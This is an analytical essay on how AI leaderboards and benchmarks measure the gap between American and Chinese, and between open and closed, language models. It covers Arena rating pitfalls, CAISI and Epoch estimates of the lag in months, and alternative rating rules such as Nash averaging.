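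The best of ten models tends to score higher than the best of five, even if the ten are no better on average. The AI Index compares the best American model with the best Chinese one, so the number of models each country enters affects the gap.

Suppose the scores of both countries' models come from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The best of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five lies 1.16 above it. With ten American models and five Chinese ones, the expected gap is

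30 × (1.54 − 1.16) ≈ 11 points

although the two countries are equally good by construction.

| American models | Chinese models | Expected American lead | Chance that a Chinese model is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 points | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 11 points | 33% |
| 20 | 5 | 21 points | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 points | 33% |
| 50 | 30 | 6 points | 38% |

The last row uses the AI Index's count of notable models for 2025, which was 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Not all of these models were on Arena, so the row is only an illustration.

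A single snapshot is also very noisy. With ten models against five, the gap has a mean of 11 points and a standard deviation of about 27. In a third of such snapshots, the country with five models would be ahead. The lead can switch from one country to the other, or the gap can move by 20 or 30 points between two dates, even if the average quality of each country's models stays the same.

These numbers assume that the models are independent draws, so they overstate the effect for near-copies, because ten versions of one model vary much less than ten separate projects. If half of the variance in scores is common to all models from one country, the expected gap for ten models against five falls from 11 points to 8. The relevant count is closer to the number of separate projects than to the number of leaderboard entries.

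Whether the 11 points are an error depends on the question being asked. A company that wants the best available model should look at the maximum, and a country with more labs is more likely to have built that model. But the maximum is a poor guide to how good a typical lab in each country is, or to how well each country turns effort into capability. In the 2025 edition's chart for February 2025, the American lead was held by only one or two labs. Google was 23 points ahead of DeepSeek and OpenAI was 4 ahead, but xAI was 74 behind and Anthropic was 78 behind.

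An average over several labs gives a steadier figure. For March 2026, the 2026 edition gives scores for Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI that average 1,493. The best models it lists from ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5, average 1,448. The gap is about 45 points, compared with 39 between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The two methods roughly agree because the leading American labs had similar scores by then. For November 2026, removing the leading American lab changes the gap more than removing the leading Chinese model. Without Google's models, the best American score would be 1,511, from Meta's Muse Wonder, and the gap would fall from 39 points to 23. Without Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max would lead the Chinese models with 1,484, and the gap would rise only to 43.

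### Release dates and missing models

A lab's score on any date comes from its latest releases, so a snapshot depends on which labs have just released a model. At the end of September 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to the text leaderboard and, five days later, Gemini 4 Argon. The top score rose from 1,509 to 1,525, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026). If Kimi K3 was already near its October score of about 1,488, the American lead grew from about 21 points to 37 in less than a week.

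The same thing probably happened just after the near-tie of February 2025. The scores in the 2025 edition date from the middle of that month. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview and xAI's Grok 3 preview have later dates in their names, 27 and 24 February. On Arena's leaderboard of November 2026, GPT-4.5 ranks 96th, Grok 3 158th, o1 168th and DeepSeek-R1 175th. By today's votes, the best American model at the end of February 2025 was well ahead of R1. DeepSeek came close to the top for a few weeks between two rounds of American releases.

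Meta is an example at the level of a single lab. In March 2026 its best model had 1,335 points, 168 behind the leader. The 2026 edition attributes this gap to a slowdown in competitive releases and adds that newer models might be coming. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder was 16 points behind. Treating the March figure as a measure of Meta's capability would have left out any models the company was still training.

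Some models are missing from the leaderboard altogether. The best Chinese model on the AI Index's chart for spring 2023 is ChatGLM-6B, a small open model with six billion parameters. The oldest Baidu model named on Arena's November 2026 page is a preview of ERNIE 5.0, so Baidu's earlier generations were probably never on the chart. A country's best model is at least as good as its best entrant, and in 2023 China's may have been far better. Some of the narrowing of the gap since then could come from stronger Chinese models joining the pool.

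A new model can also reach some of Arena's leaderboards before others. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 listed Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max on the agent and web development leaderboards, but not among the leading Chinese models on the text leaderboard. In web development, Qwen4 Max scored 1,751 points, 73 behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The next-best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 141 points behind the leader. Qwen4 Max therefore cut the Chinese deficit in web development almost in half, while the deficit on the text leaderboard was still 39 points.

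The leaderboard also includes previews, and the public may never get the exact versions it ranks. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview set the Chinese maximum in March 2026, and experimental Gemini models held three of the top four places in January 2025. Because previews show what a lab can build, an index of lab capabilities should include them, but an index of what people can use should leave them out until release. The AI Index doesn't state which of the two its chart is meant to be.

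### From first place to tenth

The 2025 edition uses a similar calculation to argue that the whole field is converging. The gap between first and tenth place fell from 11.9% in 2023 to 5.4% in early 2025, and the gap between first and second fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that a growing number of developers offer high-quality models.

The list ranks models, though, and one lab can hold several places. Suppose ten labs have one model each, spaced 10 points apart, so that tenth place is 90 points behind first. The leading lab then adds two slightly weaker versions of its best model. The model that was eighth is now tenth, so the gap between first and tenth place falls to 70 points, even though no lab has caught up with any other.

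In the top ten of January 2025, Google and OpenAI had four models each, and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and StepFun had one each. The gap of 5.4%, or about 70 points, therefore spanned models from four labs rather than ten.

By late November 2026, first and tenth place were only 26 points apart. The top ten models all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and no other lab appeared in the top 15. Anthropic had six of the top ten, all between 1,501 and 1,507 points. Fifteenth place was 34 points behind first, so the fourth-best lab trailed the leader by at least 34 points, a wider gap than the one between first and tenth place.

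Counting each lab once removes the effect of near-copies. In the 2025 edition's chart of labs, the top four (Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI) spanned 97 points. In March 2026, the top four (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) spanned 22. This narrowing is better evidence of convergence than the gap between first and tenth place, but it still depends on when and how each snapshot was taken. xAI's 1,288 points in the first chart predate Grok 3, and only the second chart uses style control. The span of at least 34 points in November suggests that the top four labs have since moved apart again.

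Ranks exaggerate such movements. On the 2026 edition's chart of the text leaderboard in early 2026, the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was about tenth. In November, the top Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, although the American lead was 39 points both times. The rank fell because more models from Google, Meta and Anthropic now sit between the top American and Chinese models.

### How the figures travel

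The 2026 edition came out in April, and its 2.7% figure was soon widely repeated. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the strongest reading in its title. Rogelberg, writing for Fortune, reported both the 39-point lead and the percentage, and quoted Stanford's summary that China seems to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes the same sentence and calls the lead "a scant 2.7 percent" in an argument about policy.

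None of these uses is a misquotation, but a reader who doesn't know Arena's scale will take 2.7% as a statement about ability.

Other accounts changed the figures. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from the United Nations University, describes Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as "all clustered within 25 Elo points of each other". The AI Index gives that range for only the first four. All six span 79 points, from Anthropic's 1,503 to DeepSeek's 1,424, and a model with a 79-point lead wins 61% of battles. The mistake is easy to make because the AI Index's highlight mentions four companies within 25 points, then lists six as the top tier in the next sentence. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, so including them in the 25-point range makes China look closer to the United States than it does in the AI Index.

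The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap "has collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a difference in Arena scores divided by a score, whereas the older figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly on four fixed tests. The 2025 edition of the AI Index dates those older figures to the end of 2023, and their range starts at 13.5, not 17.5. A like-for-like comparison would set 2.7% against the 9.26% of January 2024, although the two come from different exports.

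The same article calls the gap "2.7% and shrinking" and contrasts it with American private investment 23 times as high as China's. But in the AI Index's own series, the gap had grown from 0.4% a year earlier. The contrast with spending also doesn't support any conclusion about the return on investment, because arena scores, unlike dollars, have no meaningful zero from which to calculate a ratio.

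Claims made in Congress have relied less on Arena. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to the House select committee on China on 16 April, Chan (2026) put China's lag at several months or more.

 

Expressing a gap as a lag in time at least avoids the arbitrary zero of Arena's scale. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, appeared in March, before the 2026 edition of the AI Index. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes the paper's finding that Chinese labs "have narrowed performance gaps" with the top Western models. That claim is much easier to defend than the 2.7% figure because it contains no number.

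### The AI Index's own caveats

Stanford HAI warns about the limits of its data in both editions. In the 2026 edition, it notes that voters may not prefer the correct answer, that use on Arena may not represent how people use models generally, and that the order, length and style of answers can sway votes. It cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* on private variants and concludes that a model's rank may partly reflect adaptation to Arena. It recommends using Arena alongside other evidence, not as an absolute score, and points out that the confidence intervals of many leading models overlap.

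These warnings are sensible, but they concern what voters reward and don't cover the step from comparing models to comparing countries. The AI Index gives no margin of error for the gap, no count of the models behind each maximum, and no explanation of why its figure for February 2025 changed. Most of the caveats also appear several pages from the chart, so people rarely repeat them when they cite the number.

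### Why the convergence is probably real

The narrowing since 2023 is too large for the number of entrants to explain. With a spread of 30 points, ten American models against a single Chinese one would produce an expected gap of 46 points, less than half of the 103 points in January 2024. The later revision of 18 points is also small by comparison. Either Chinese models improved faster than American ones, or much stronger Chinese models existed in early 2024 but were missing from the pool. The second explanation may account for part of the change, particularly for 2023. But the gap also narrowed over 2024 on fixed tests, where a model's score doesn't depend on the other models. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a further fall in the gap from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

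China's position no longer depends on one lab. In February 2025, DeepSeek was the only Chinese company on the AI Index's chart of leading labs. In November 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had models within 6 points of each other, at 1,488, 1,484 and 1,482. Each score is based on more than 34,000 votes, so luck with early voters is unlikely to have lifted all three.

Private testing probably doesn't create the convergence. Most of the variants the Cohere team could trace in early 2025 came from Meta, Google and Amazon. If American labs gained more from publishing their best variants, the true gap between the countries was smaller than the published one.

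The evidence for what has happened since early 2025 is weaker. The published gap has ranged from 5 to 39 points, and a few releases account for most of the movement. In the same week of November 2026, the gap was 39 points on the text leaderboard and 73 on the web development leaderboard, so the size of the American lead also depends on what people ask the models to do.

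## The same gaps measured without pairwise votes

A fixed test doesn't involve weighting opponents or dividing a limited number of votes among models, so one model's score doesn't change when another joins or drops out. But someone still has to choose the questions, and a gap between countries is still measured by comparing two models.

### Bloomberg's percentage

LiveBench is a public set of tests with checkable answers, whose makers regularly replace questions so that models can't learn them in training. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, uses it to compare the best American and Chinese models. According to The Next Web, the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the twelve months before it dropped to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

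Unlike Arena scores, these percentages have a real zero, the score of a model that gets nothing right. They still depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the American model solves 60% of a set of hard questions and the Chinese model solves 50%, so the Chinese model is 17% behind. If the test adds an equal number of easy questions that both models always solve, the scores become 80% and 75%, and the gap falls to 6%.

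The comparison is also still between each country's best models. The June fall came with the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the September fall with a single DeepSeek model. A country's figure can therefore halve in a month without any change at its other labs.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested GLM-5.2 in July, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table gives the percentage of each test that the models solved.

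| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 40.7 | 57.2 | – | 21.4 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 70.5 | 65.6 | 32 | 39.3 |
| Porting programs to another language (PortBench) | 78.0 | 80.1 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81.0 | 89.6 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | – | 46 | – |
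| Science olympiad questions (FrontierScience) | 79.0 | 83.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 95.5 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| School mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96.4 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solves fewer than half as many hacking puzzles, so the overall gap depends on how much each subject counts. In May, CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which puts V4 Pro an average of 20 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 across the nine tests it took. If each test counted equally, the average gap would fall to 14 points, because three of the nine tests are in mathematics, where the gap is smaller.

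CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own technical report, and V4 Pro scored about the same on those tests as models only two months old.

The choice of tests may also explain part of the apparent progress between May and July. Outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking puzzles, but CAISI had also dropped the ARC-AGI-2 test, on which V4 Pro was 33 points behind.

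Government access partly solves the problem of missing models. CAISI could test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview and 19 below GPT-5.5, the better of the two publicly released models. CAISI also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so its results reflect what the labs can build rather than what the public can use.

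The latest evaluation of a Kimi model is a joint one with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It came out on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The day before, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, had written that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. UK AISI and CAISI found a much wider gap in hacking:

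- Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best released models.

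The same model can score differently on a fixed test from one evaluation to the next. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the evaluation, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. In mathematics, its scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI's most recent assessment of a Chinese model, dated 17 September, covers GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

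### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Tests wear out as models approach full marks, and evaluators rarely run every model on every test. To put old and new models on one scale, CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task at the same time. It borrows the method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θᵢ − δⱼ

Here p is the chance that model i solves task j, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task in place of one of the two competitors, and the model wins if it solves the task.

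CAISI fitted its May scores to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. On its scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. These points aren't comparable to Arena's 39 points, which measure how often voters prefer one answer to another.

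If every model attempts every task, and each task counts equally, the fit ranks the models by the number of tasks they solve. Adding a model therefore can't change the order of the others, although it can on Arena. It can still change the distances between them, because its results affect the estimates of task difficulty.

The other models in the pool matter more when the two being compared took different tests. For simplicity, assume all tasks within a test are equally difficult. Suppose A solves half of test X, B solves half of test Y, and neither takes the other's test. We can tell which test was harder only from the results of a third model that took both.

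| Models that took both tests | Their results on X and Y | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| C | 50% and 80% | 241 points |
| D | 60% and 70% | 77 points |
| C and D | as above | 156 points |

A's and B's own results are the same in all three rows. The gap between them depends entirely on the models that link the two tests, much as a gap on Arena can depend on a few shared opponents.

CAISI's evaluations contain milder cases. V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, so CAISI used the fitted model to estimate its score of 32% on the full set. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider interval than the other models' scores.

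The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in a similar way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The October 2025 edition put GPT-5 at 150.0 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 139.6. In the May 2026 edition, GPT-5 was still at 150.0, but R1 had risen to 142.2, so the gap between two unchanged models had shrunk by a quarter. Epoch had added new models and results and had begun to give all versions of a model one score, so readers can't tell from the published scores alone how much each change contributed.

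### How far behind in months

Measuring the gap as a lag in time avoids part of this problem. The lag depends on which older model the newer one matches, so stretching the whole scale doesn't change it. But measuring it requires a rule for what counts as a match.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

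The 5% rule favours models with uncertain scores. If a model has taken few tests, its score varies more between resamples, so it more often beats a better model by chance.

Evaluators also measure the gap from different starting dates. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, the best open model in its May table, a score of 151.6, just above GPT-5. CAISI likewise matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, and it counts its eight months from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch counts from the last day a model of that level was still at the frontier. Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 points, had passed that level by 18 November, only five months before V4 Pro came out. The counting rule could therefore explain much of the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight.

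The choice of tests greatly affects the measured lag, even when the counting rule is the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag from the release of the earliest closed model with an equal score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of multiple tests. The table compares its lags for two models with CAISI's and those implied by the developers' own claims.

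| Open-weight model | Developer's claim | Artificial Analysis index | CAISI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 months | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 months or less, for coding | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

Private tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. Epoch also reports that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. It adds that closed labs don't always release their best models, so both effects would make the published lag shorter than the true one.

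Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla finds that open models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would need about 3.1 months to reach the current level of closed models.

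The most recent estimate, from 3 December, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). K3.1 Pro was in the rankings by 26 October, so a lag counted to 3 December would be at least 38 days longer than one counted to its release.

**The estimates are mostly longer in cybersecurity.** Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a separate cyber index that Epoch published in October 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was shorter in cybersecurity, at a little over four months, than overall. The October figure of 6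 to 7 months doesn't establish that the gap has widened again, because the tests differ.

### Matching dates

The table compares these measures with Arena's text leaderboard for roughly the same periods of 2026. The Arena gaps for March come from Stanford HAI's AI Index.

| Gap and period | Arena | Bloomberg Intelligence | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
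| US–China, March to May | 39 points | 9% | – | 8 points | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| US–China, June to early August | 13 points | 6% | – | – | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| US–China, October | 37 points | about 3% | 3 points | – | – |
| Open–closed, March to May | 49 points | – | – | 8 points | 4 months (Epoch AI) |
| Open–closed, June | – | – | – | – | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis index) |
| Open–closed, 1 September | – | – | 3 points | 5 points | 4.4 months (Mozilla) |
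| Open–closed, early December | – | – | 11 to 12 points | – | 93 days (Raschka) |

Epoch's 8 points appear twice because Kimi K2.6 was both the best Chinese model and the best open one in its May table.

The three measures of the US–China gap fell together from spring to summer, then diverged. By October, Arena's gap had nearly tripled, while Bloomberg's had halved. This is probably partly because each had scored different models. Arena's gap grew with the American releases of late September, while Bloomberg's figure followed a DeepSeek release that month.

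The Chinese models compared also differed. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 박 (2026) reported on 26 October that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. On Arena's text leaderboard, the best Chinese model was still the older Kimi K3.

By 4 December the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, up from 3, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models are the most likely cause, although a revision of the index could have contributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points on Epoch's index in October and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The gap between the best models jumps with each release on fixed tests too.

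The gap sizes can't be compared across columns, because Arena points, Epoch index points and percentages of LiveBench answers are different units. Time is the only unit that several of the measures share. March's 39-point Arena gap corresponds to anywhere from three months to more than a year, which is consistent with both Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight.

Some of the largest differences in the measured gap come from the choice of tasks. Chinese models nearly match American ones on school mathematics and graduate science questions, where all the leading models score above 90%, but they fall well behind on exploits, abstract puzzles and porting whole programs. The gap on Arena also varied by task in November, when the American lead was wider in web development than on general text prompts.

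## Ratings and reports that depend less on the pool

A model's score on a fixed test doesn't depend on other models, but the test doesn't measure which model's answers people prefer when they ask their own questions, as Arena's votes do. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the votes while reducing the pool's influence. Some proposals replace the Bradley-Terry fit with another rule, while others keep the fit and change which battles Arena runs or what it publishes.

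### Independence of clones

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition for voting rules called independence of clones. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule meets the condition if adding or removing a clone never changes a non-clone's chance of winning. The Borda count doesn't meet it. In the five-voter election described earlier, every voter ranked C directly below A, so C was a clone of A, and adding C made B lose.

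*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar condition to ratings. An exact copy of a model must get the same rating as the original and leave all other ratings unchanged. When a Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the data exactly, its ratings generally fail this test because the copy counts as one more opponent. The family correction discussed earlier doesn't help because it also counts every copy.

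### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a rule that ignores exact copies. They treat evaluation as a game between two players who each pick a model:

1. Convert each pair's win rate into a lead in points, L.
2. Let each player pick models at random, with any probabilities they like. A player's payoff is the average lead of their model over the other player's model.
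3. Find the equilibrium, a mix of models that no model beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
4. Score each model by its average lead over that mix:

score of i = Σⱼ qⱼ Lᵢⱼ

Here q is each model's probability in the equilibrium. Models in the mix score zero, and all others score zero or less.

In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 99% of battles. Any sensible method rates the three models equally, and each gets a third of the equilibrium weight. The example then adds a copy of C.

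| Model | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Against C's copy | Bradley-Terry score | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 99% | 1% | 1% | −90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1% | – | 99% | 99% | 90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 99% | 1% | – | 50% | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C's copy | 99% | 1% | 50% | – | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

With equal votes per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit now puts B about 180 points above A, because B nearly always beats C and its copy, while A nearly always loses to both. In the equilibrium, C and its copy split the one-third probability that C had alone, so the Nash averages stay at zero.

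### What Nash averaging gives up

In the earlier four-model example, A beats each of the others more often than not, so the equilibrium consists of A alone. Each other model's score is then how far it trails A in their direct comparisons. B is 35 points behind A whether or not D is in the pool, whereas adding D to the Bradley-Terry fit put B in first place.

But B and D now tie for second place, 35 points behind A, although B wins 80% of its battles against D. Nash averaging gives those battles no weight because neither model is in the equilibrium.

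It also uses few of the votes. Suppose a model has 30,000 decisive votes, spread evenly over about 300 opponents, and the leader holds all the equilibrium weight. Only the 100 or so votes against the leader count towards the model's score, so its standard error is about 35 points. If all the votes counted, it would be 2 points.

**A small change in one result can also shift the scores abruptly.** Suppose a new model, E, joins the four. It beats C and D, loses to B in 60% of their battles, and is almost even with A. If A wins 51% of its battles with E, A is still the whole equilibrium and B stays 35 points behind. If E wins 51%, A, B and E form a cycle and all three tie for first. Arena would need nearly 10,000 decisive votes between A and E to tell the two cases apart. In a Bradley-Terry fit of the five models, the same change would move the gap between A and B by about 3 points.

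Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way, and that the choice of models determines which results matter. They tested the method with 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best AI systems, although those systems had higher average scores.

Arena's records don't suit the method well, since it needs a win rate for every pair of models. The older log analysed earlier contained matches for only about 40% of the possible pairs.

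### Ratings from a game with three players

Adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings that Nash averaging produces from win rates, but adding copies of a prompt can. If visitors send many similar prompts, the models that answer them well get higher win rates in every pairing. Marris and colleagues therefore add a third player to the game, who picks the prompt or task and scores higher when the two models' results differ more.

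Their *deviation rating* uses a looser kind of equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws two models and a task from a known distribution and recommends one choice to each player. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice instead. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who commits to it:

rating of i = average of (payoff with i − payoff with the recommended model)

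Many distributions can be equilibria, so Marris and colleagues choose among them step by step. They minimize the largest expected change in payoff from switching to any one model, fix the ratings that reach that minimum, and repeat for the rest. Adding an exact copy of a model only repeats an existing condition, so it can't alter any rating. If one model does at least as well as another in every situation, its rating is at least as high.

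Marris and colleagues couldn't apply the method to Arena's votes, because it needs results for all models on each prompt and Arena compares only two. They instead used August 2024 results from LiveBench, which had 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on a different task. Claude, for example, was strong at writing code and Gemini at summarising. The tie is useful to someone choosing a model for one task, but it gives little basis for a headline about which lab or country leads.

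Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to Arena in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models' answers to the 500 ArenaHard prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini itself did badly. With 250 added prompts, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in both of their equilibrium rankings even with 500 added.

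Before Liu and colleagues added any copies, their rankings differed from Elo's for only a few models, and by only a place or two. The version based on a Nash equilibrium separated the leaders, while the version with a referee tied the top three. The judge may have favoured models from its own family, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the result as an objective ranking. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because every method used the same judgments.

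The guarantee covers only exact copies. With nearly identical prompts, the rankings changed gradually instead of staying fixed. A small set of prompts that separated the strongest models also had most of the influence on the ratings.

The amount of data that deviation ratings need is a serious obstacle. Arena's November list had 427 models, which form about 91,000 pairs. One judgment per pair on each of 500 prompts would take about 45 million judgments, roughly nine times the number of votes used for the text leaderboard. Deviation ratings are also hard to explain because each one is a loss in an imagined game, whereas a gap in Arena points converts into a chance of winning.

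### Should repeated prompts count?

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to ignoring copies of tasks. If copies never count, an evaluator cannot give an important task more weight. The equilibrium ratings may also depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data on others.

This objection is strong for Arena. If a thousand visitors ask for help with similar spreadsheets, those prompts show what people want from a model, and ignoring them would make the ranking less useful to those people. But one person who sends the same prompt a thousand times to help a favourite model should not get a thousand times the influence. Arena's limit on battles from the most common prompts is a rough compromise.

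Some voting rules ignore copies of candidates and still count every voter, which fits Arena's purpose better. But Marris and colleagues point out that these rules usually work from orderings and discard the size of each win. They could rank the models but not measure the gaps between them.

### When voters disagree

Protection against copies doesn't help a large minority whose favourite model is ranked last. In the example from Haghtalab and colleagues described earlier, 60% of voters rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c on top, so someone in the minority who tries the top three sees only their three least favourite models.

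Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of the list to serve such groups. They call a list of k models *locally stable* if, for each model left off it, at most 1/k of voters prefer that model to everything on the list. The list a, b, c fails because 40% of voters prefer f to all three, and the limit is a third. Replacing c with f makes it stable. Their method picks a few models that suit many voters, sets those voters aside, and picks the next models for the rest.

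They tested it on simulated voters built from Arena's release of about 140,000 votes. The simulation included the 20 highest-scoring models and a group of voters for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Voters' preferences in each group varied around that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When voters within a group mostly agreed, Arena's method violated the condition for the top four and the top five. With more disagreement, it failed only for the top five, and with the most disagreement, it didn't fail at all. The new rankings met the condition for top lists of every length.

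The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a single list, it allows the dissatisfied share to reach about 16 times the limit, so it guarantees nothing for lists with fewer than 16 entries. The method also has to choose each visitor's pairs based on earlier answers, so nobody can run it on Arena's existing logs.

Pluralistic rankings solve a different problem from the one caused by copies of a model. Model f ranks in the top three even though it loses 60% of its battles against every rival. A high place in such a ranking means that some sizeable group likes the model, so it isn't evidence that one country's model generally beats another's.

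### Why every rule depends on the candidates

Suppose that when a pool contains only two models, a rating rule sets the gap between them to the one implied by their battles. In the earlier example, rated as pairs, A is 35 points ahead of B, B is 70 ahead of C, and A is 147 ahead of C. If each model has a single score, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. But 35 and 70 make 105, not 147, so at least one gap must change when all three models are in the pool.

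The argument applies to any rule that gives each model a single score. Nash averaging keeps both of A's leads in this example and increases B's lead over C from 70 points to 112.

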